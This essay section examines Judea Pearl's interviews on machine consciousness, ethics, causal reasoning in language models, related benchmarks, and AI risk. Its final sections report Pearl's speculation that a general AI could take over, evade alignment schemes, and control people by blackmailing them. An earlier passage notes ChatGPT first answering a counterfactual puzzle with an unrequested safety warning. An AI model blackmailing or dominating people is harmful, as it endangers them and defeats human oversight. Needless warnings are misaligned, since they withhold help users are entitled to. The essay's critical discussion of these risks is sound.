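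Pearl defined consciousness as "having a blueprint of your software", a rough model of a machine's own abilities, beliefs and desires that it could consult and modify in imagination. He told Ford that a complete blueprint would violate Turing's halting problem, the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. A program can contain its own full text, though, so the proof isn't quite the reason. It rules out a general method for predicting what programs will do. Pearl said that when people tell him self-knowledge is only part of consciousness and try to explain the rest, "I lose them." His definition gives engineers something to build, but it doesn't address whether such a machine would feel anything.

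### Evil and compassion

In the interview with Quanta Magazine, Pearl defined evil as the belief that one's own greed or grievance overrides the norms of society. He pictured a mind as a set of software modules. One permits a hungry person to act to satisfy the hunger, and others maintain social norms. A robot would be capable of evil if it consistently ignored the modules that maintain norms.

The word "grievance" has a personal background. Jihadists in Pakistan murdered Pearl's son Daniel, a Wall Street Journal reporter, in 2002, and Pearl complained to Fridman that people had come to accept terrorism as a normal way of pursuing a grievance. He also said that anyone could become a Nazi after long enough indoctrination. This complicates his definition, because in a society of Nazis a robot should ignore the modules that maintain the local norms. Pearl did speak of "universal norms", but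 a robot would need some way to tell these from the norms it happened to learn.

Compassion is one of the modules Pearl named. He told Fridman that a machine could use its model of itself as a model of someone else, so it would not have to start from nothing to understand another person's pain. He imagined the machine thinking, "Oh, you're like me," and therefore "I will not hate you."

The "therefore" is doubtful, because someone can predict that a person will suffer without wanting to prevent it. A torturer also needs a good model of pain, and a swindler has to know what the victim hopes for.

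The best reply available to Pearl draws on his remark to Ford that emotions are a "priority-setting machine", which can override reasoning when something is urgent. In a creature's model of itself, pain is not just a fact to predict but comes with a strong push to make it stop. If the creature imagines another's pain with the same machinery, it may feel some of the same push. A machine built like this would have a reason to care, but its designers would have to give it aversions close enough to ours and make sure it still felt the push when the pain was someone else's. Pearl and Mackenzie write that once a machine has self-awareness, "empathy and fairness follow". They draw this conclusion too quickly, and it is hard to reconcile with Pearl's own account of evil, in which a robot can have a compassion module and ignore it. Pearl was more careful with Fridman, calling causal reasoning a "necessary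 component" of an ethical machine.

### A new species

The difference affects how dangerous such machines would be. In *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and the Big Questions*, Pearl and Mackenzie expect that moral robots would make many apocalyptic fears irrelevant, and that people might even learn justice from them. In 2022, Pearl still thought that machines would tell right from wrong as reliably as people do. But in an interview that year with the Spanish magazine XL Semanal, he compared building them to raising children, who usually adopt their parents' values but occasionally turn out to be another Putin.

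Pearl was already uneasy about AI when he spoke to Ford in 2018. He said people were breeding "a new species of intelligent animals" that would at first be tame, like chickens and dogs, but would later pursue their own aims. He did not know how to be cautious about this without suppressing science.

Pearl went further with Fridman, though not as far as he would from 2023 on. He said the new species could exceed human abilities, breed itself and "take over the world, absolutely", and that "we don't even understand what it means" to control it. The only precedent he could think of was human evolution, which he joked had not been very successful. Fridman answered that people were looking to researchers like him to make sure the second case went well. Pearl replied that having one precedent did not mean total ignorance, because there were at least theories about what might happen. But he had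 nothing to add on how to control such machines, and said he felt "helpless in contributing to this argument because I know so little".

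## The interviews since ChatGPT: what language models changed

In 2019 Pearl was still sure about what machine learning could not do, but ChatGPT made him reconsider. In September 2023 Amstat News, the magazine of the American Statistical Association, published *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), an interview by his co-author Dana Mackenzie. Pearl said that he was impressed by ChatGPT and GPT-4, which are large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to predict text. He said he had to rethink his proof that observational studies cannot answer causal questions, because he had not considered that the text might contain causal information.

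### The firing squad again

Pearl had asked ChatGPT whether the prisoner would have lived if one rifleman had held his fire. Its first reply was a warning that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, it answered that the other soldier could still have killed the prisoner, and it eventually gave what Pearl called "an A+ answer". The prisoner would have died anyway because either shot was enough, and ChatGPT correctly called this overdetermination.

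That last answer opens with "Given the additional information", so Pearl's prompts had probably supplied part of the reasoning. In spring 2024 he described the process more fully to the podcaster Alex Molak, in *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*. The program kept needing him to spell out assumptions that it could have derived from the story, and he called the process "an exercise in prompting". We can't tell from a conversation like this how much of the answer came from ChatGPT and how much from Pearl.

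It was enough to change his mind about the ladder, though. When Mackenzie asked whether AI was still on the lowest level, Pearl said that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore", because text can carry information from levels two and three. He put this too strongly. The causal hierarchy theorem never covered written claims about causes, so he had to give up only his broader claim about machine learning.

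But Pearl also said ChatGPT had no causal model of its own, and so no structure into which it could fit new knowledge. Someone who moved from the firing squad problem to one about inoculations with the same structure would have to prompt it again from scratch, he said, because "it won't generalize." He thought people were different because they are born with a causal template that they keep updating.

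Pearl placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn from many games that one move wins more often than another, but he said it can infer nothing about a third move it hasn't tried, or about the effect of doing two things together. He is right about combinations. If two drugs each raise the recovery rate by ten points, separate trials won't show whether the effects add up or cancel out when a patient takes both. But his claim about the third move is too strong. In a later interview he described Arthur Samuel's early checkers program, which learned how much weight to give to various features of a position. Such a program can evaluate a new position, as long as the features matter there in much the same way.

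### World models written by people

Pearl told Molak that an LLM makes a "salad of rumors" out of the causal models of everyone who wrote its training text. He held the same view in the summer of 2026, when Ryan Peterman, a software engineer with a podcast, interviewed him for The Peterman Pod's *Turing Award Winner*. The Chinese portal 网易 reported on the conversation on 9 August in *图灵奖得主Judea Pearl：理解因果的模型才能走向AGI* (2026). Pearl put his 2023 point better in this interview, saying that LLMs "do not violate the restriction of the ladder" because they start with information from its higher levels. For example, their training text includes what doctors concluded about smoking after looking at patients.

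In *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, a podcast episode of 16 January, the writer Sam Harris (2026) asked Pearl whether more data and computing power would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Pearl said no, citing "mathematical limitations that are not crossable by scaling up", according to StationLM's transcript. Harris asked why developers couldn't feed in hospital data as well as doctors' articles, and Pearl answered that causes do not follow from correlations.

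The mathematics supports only part of this. As Pearl had told Molak, the kind of data matters, not the amount. But developers who scale up their models also add reports of experiments and let the models act and learn from the results. The theorem does not establish how much models can learn this way.

Molak had raised a related objection, drawing on work by Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind, that a model trained only on text may still learn *how* to find causes. Lampinen had shown that, in simple cases, models could apply strategies for finding causes to new problems. Pearl replied that copying somebody's model of the world is different from learning one from data. That's true, but a student who learns from a textbook how to run a controlled trial can then discover things that no textbook contains.

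Peterman reminded Pearl of his own slogan, "faking it is having it". Pearl said the slogan rested on the argument behind the mini-Turing test, that a machine with a stored list of answers would need an impossibly large memory. He said an LLM gets around this because it can "steal from the Internet". An LLM could certainly have copied the answer to the firing squad example, which Pearl had been writing about for years, but not the answer to a story that nobody had told before. His claim therefore depends on how well the models do with new stories.

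### The same story in disguise

Suppose a sensor detects a power cut and alerts a controller. The controller then starts two generators, either of which can keep the lights on. Would the lights have stayed on if the first generator had failed to start? This example has the same causal structure as the firing squad, so someone who understands why the prisoner would still have died will see the answer at once.

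Researchers were testing LLMs on causal stories by 2023. Zhijing Jin, Bernhard Schölkopf and others built CLadder, a benchmark that generates small stories on all three levels of the ladder, with the correct answers. Another group titled its paper "Causal parrots: Large language models may talk causality but are not causal" (cited in *CausaLab*, 2026). When Molak mentioned that models did much worse if the stories used letters instead of familiar objects, Pearl took this to mean that the models had "the baby world" under control. Molak pointed out that people also find letters harder.

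In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) measured this effect in more recent models. They took questions from CLadder and two other benchmarks, CRASS and e-CARE, and replaced the meaningful names with placeholders while keeping the causal structure and the probabilities. The models had been trained to follow instructions, and the prompts in the main test included no worked examples.

| Benchmark | Drop in accuracy, models of 3.8 to 14 billion parameters | Drop in accuracy, nine frontier models |
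|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 7.6 points | not reported |
| CRASS | 27.0 points | 29.6 points |
| e-CARE | 11.1 points | 18.0 points |

Scores dropped in 39 of 40 model-benchmark pairs. The drop was 17 times smaller on CLadder questions that already used made-up words, which suggests that losing familiar words caused it.

The largest drops, on CRASS and e-CARE, are the hardest to interpret because the questions are about everyday situations. A person can say what happens to a glass dropped on a stone floor, but not to a "V1" dropped on a "V2", so a model that does badly without the names may just have lost information that anyone would need. CLadder is a better test because its questions include the structure and the probabilities, so a good reasoner could ignore the names. The drop there is smaller, but models typically score only 50 to 70 percent on CLadder's yes-or-no questions, where guessing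 gives about 50, so their scores can't drop much before reaching chance. Yu and Zhou conclude that such models show little evidence of structural causal reasoning. Worked examples narrowed the gap, but mainly because the smaller models got worse at the original questions.

These results fit Pearl's prediction fairly well for models that answer in this way, but they are weaker evidence about models trained to reason at length before they answer. *METER* (2026) compares both kinds on questions about a given text, at three levels: finding causes, predicting interventions and answering counterfactuals. Accuracy fell from each level to the next. The two kinds of model were about equally good at finding causes, but the reasoning models did much better on the harder questions. People scored 95.8, 92.8 and 91.0 percent, so they also found counterfactuals hardest, though not by much. It would be odd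 for training in reasoning to help most at the top of the ladder if an LLM only summarized what people had written.

*Better Think Thrice* (2026) offers a different explanation for the trouble with counterfactuals. It argues that models train on questions and answers about the facts as they are, and rarely on the same questions with one fact changed, so they learn only part of what they need to answer counterfactual questions. This is hard to reconcile with Pearl's remark that text contains information from level three, but both may be true, because people write a great deal about what would have happened if a general or a goalkeeper had acted differently, and very little about most other things that could have been different.

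So Pearl was probably right that ChatGPT would not reliably apply the lesson of the firing squad to a new story. His explanation, that an LLM has no causal model, is harder to defend now that some models do much better than others on the same questions.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

There is also a theoretical reason to think a network could acquire a causal model without anyone building it in. Richens and Everitt prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent which makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Their proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices.

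The two lights that always match are a simple example. An agent can either take 70p or bet that light Y will be on, which pays £1 if it is and nothing if it isn't. We tell the agent that someone will switch X on by hand. If X controls Y, Y will come on, and the agent should bet. If Y controls X, Y still follows its coin, so the bet is worth 50p on average and the agent should take the 70p. So if an agent always chooses correctly, we can tell from its choice which light controls the other.

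Its choices also give away the probabilities. Suppose that with probability q someone switches on Y itself, and otherwise switches on X as before. Write p for the unknown probability that Y is on after someone sets X. The overall chance that Y is on is then:

q + (1 − q)p

A perfect agent will start to bet when this reaches 0.7. If we raise q gradually and the agent starts to bet at q = 0.4, then 0.4 + 0.6p = 0.7, and p = 0.5. This is the coin's own probability, so setting X has no effect on Y. Richens and Everitt use tipping points like this to recover the arrows and probabilities for everything that affects the payoff. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than perfect, the recovered model has a small error that grows in proportion to the shortfall.

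The theorem depends on demanding assumptions. The agent must do well under every mixture of a broad class of changes, including changes to things it cannot observe. The payoff rule must be known, and the agent's decision must not affect the environment, which is true of a program that classifies X-rays but not of a robot that moves toys around. The theorem also excludes a few finely balanced environments in which some cause never affects the best choice.

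The result supports Pearl's belief that robust intelligence needs a causal model, but it also implies that nobody has to write the model down or even know that it is there. It is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because an agent that copes with all these interventions must have got information about them, or suitable assumptions, from somewhere. The recovered model can be used to predict the effects of interventions, but generally not what would have happened in a particular case, which is the top rung of Pearl's ladder. The result also doesn't establish whether any existing LLM is adaptable enough for it to apply.

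### Raw data and the robot scientist

Pearl told Peterman that a test without the articles would settle the matter. The system would get raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, "not data that was chewed by our Internet articles", and some experiments to run. The test would show whether it could work as an automated scientist. He thought that no current LLM could do this.

A system that had never learned from human writing would have no language in which to report its findings, and no human scientist starts from so little. A fairer test "without the articles" would let the system keep its education but put it in a world that no article describes, such as a simulated disease with invented symptoms. The system would still need to experiment, since passive records alone would not be enough. *CausaLab*, an environment in which AI systems look for causes interactively, is a step towards such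 a test.

In 2026 Pearl argued against LLMs on their own, but he conceded a good deal when Peterman pressed him. Peterman asked about a robot baby that plays with toys at random and feeds what it records into an LLM. Pearl did not deny that it would discover things, and turned immediately to the danger. Later Peterman asked whether a fleet of robots that keep experimenting and pooling their results could supply some of what was missing. Pearl said "Sure," though he would still want to know how people do it. He also saw no obstacle to reaching AGI by combining an LLM, which is good at estimating probabilities from limited samples, with methods for reasoning about interventions and counterfactuals.

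Some LLMs already plan experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested decided what to try and described each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carried out the experiment and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

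Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, from organizations that included OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to read up on the field first. At least two experts tried each problem, with the same coding agent and the same limits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score, the model would typically have needed about 17. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

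In 2018 Pearl asked for a robot scientist that could plan an experiment and answer open questions. Opus 5.5 meets that standard, at least in this field. It worked on new problems whose solutions were not online, planning experiments and using the results to plan better ones.

It did not pass the raw-data test, because the model had learned from what people have written about machine learning and could use the internet while it worked. Its task was also to get a high score, which a researcher can often do by finding out what works without finding out why. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback, whereas a study of the effect of smoking on cancer may take decades.

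### The urge to control

This progress did not reassure Pearl. "I used to feel safe about AI," he told Mackenzie in 2023. He had compared developing AI to bringing up children, but the comparison no longer comforted him, because these teenagers would be "a hundred million times faster" than their parents, and he did not know how to begin to talk about controlling them. He was exaggerating his earlier calm, since he had told Fridman in 2019 that a new species could take over the world. He had, however, lost confidence in moral education. He still expected AGI to feel regret and responsibility in some form, but he no longer trusted these feelings to hold. He said that Homo sapiens had wiped out the Neanderthals and that a machine might try out domination and "decide it's fun".

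Pearl worried mainly that dictators and greedy businesses would use ChatGPT, and he wanted some regulation to keep it away from them. He also complained that it was drawing money and effort away from general AI. Mackenzie asked whether that might be a good thing, given the danger. Pearl said he was torn: "Maybe it's a blessing that ChatGPT is so stupid".

By January 2026 he was telling Harris that he could not imagine any design that would guarantee a machine's alignment with human survival. Harris brought up a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine always stays unsure what people want and keeps trying to find out. Pearl called it "a nice frame" but thought that a new species could get around it. He was also unimpressed by people who put the risk of catastrophe at 5 or 20 percent, because nobody has the means to calculate it. He said several times that he saw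 no theoretical obstacle to machines taking over, which is a reason to think it possible but doesn't show how likely it is either.

He gave Peterman a more specific reason to expect trouble. A baby in a crib is restless until it knows which toys make a noise, because it wants to feel in control of its surroundings. Pearl thinks this urge separates people from monkeys, who want the banana but don't care how bananas grow. A machine with general intelligence would need the same urge. People are part of its surroundings, so it would try to control them too, perhaps by blackmailing them with what it knew about their private lives. Pearl said that if its designers left the urge out, they would no longer be building anything like a human mind.

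Pearl's argument is weakest where it moves from curiosity to control. The baby in his own example settles down once it understands the toys, and a person can want to know how people behave without wanting to control them. Opus 5.5 planned experiments better than the experts on problems that other people had set, so a machine may not need a child's restlessness to be good at science. Pearl could answer that a system that has to cope by itself in a changing world will eventually find people in its way, whatever first made it curious. That seems plausible for a machine with its own aims and a lot of freedom to act, but much less plausible for one that works on a narrow task under supervision.

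Pearl did not sound gloomy. While talking to Peterman, he suggested that a robot might become a benevolent God, just and almighty, and that people would at least know which sacrifices it wanted. "It's the first time I think about it," he said. "Maybe it's gonna be good." He also meant to keep working on AI. He had told Harris that he wanted to understand what intelligence can do because he wanted to understand himself.
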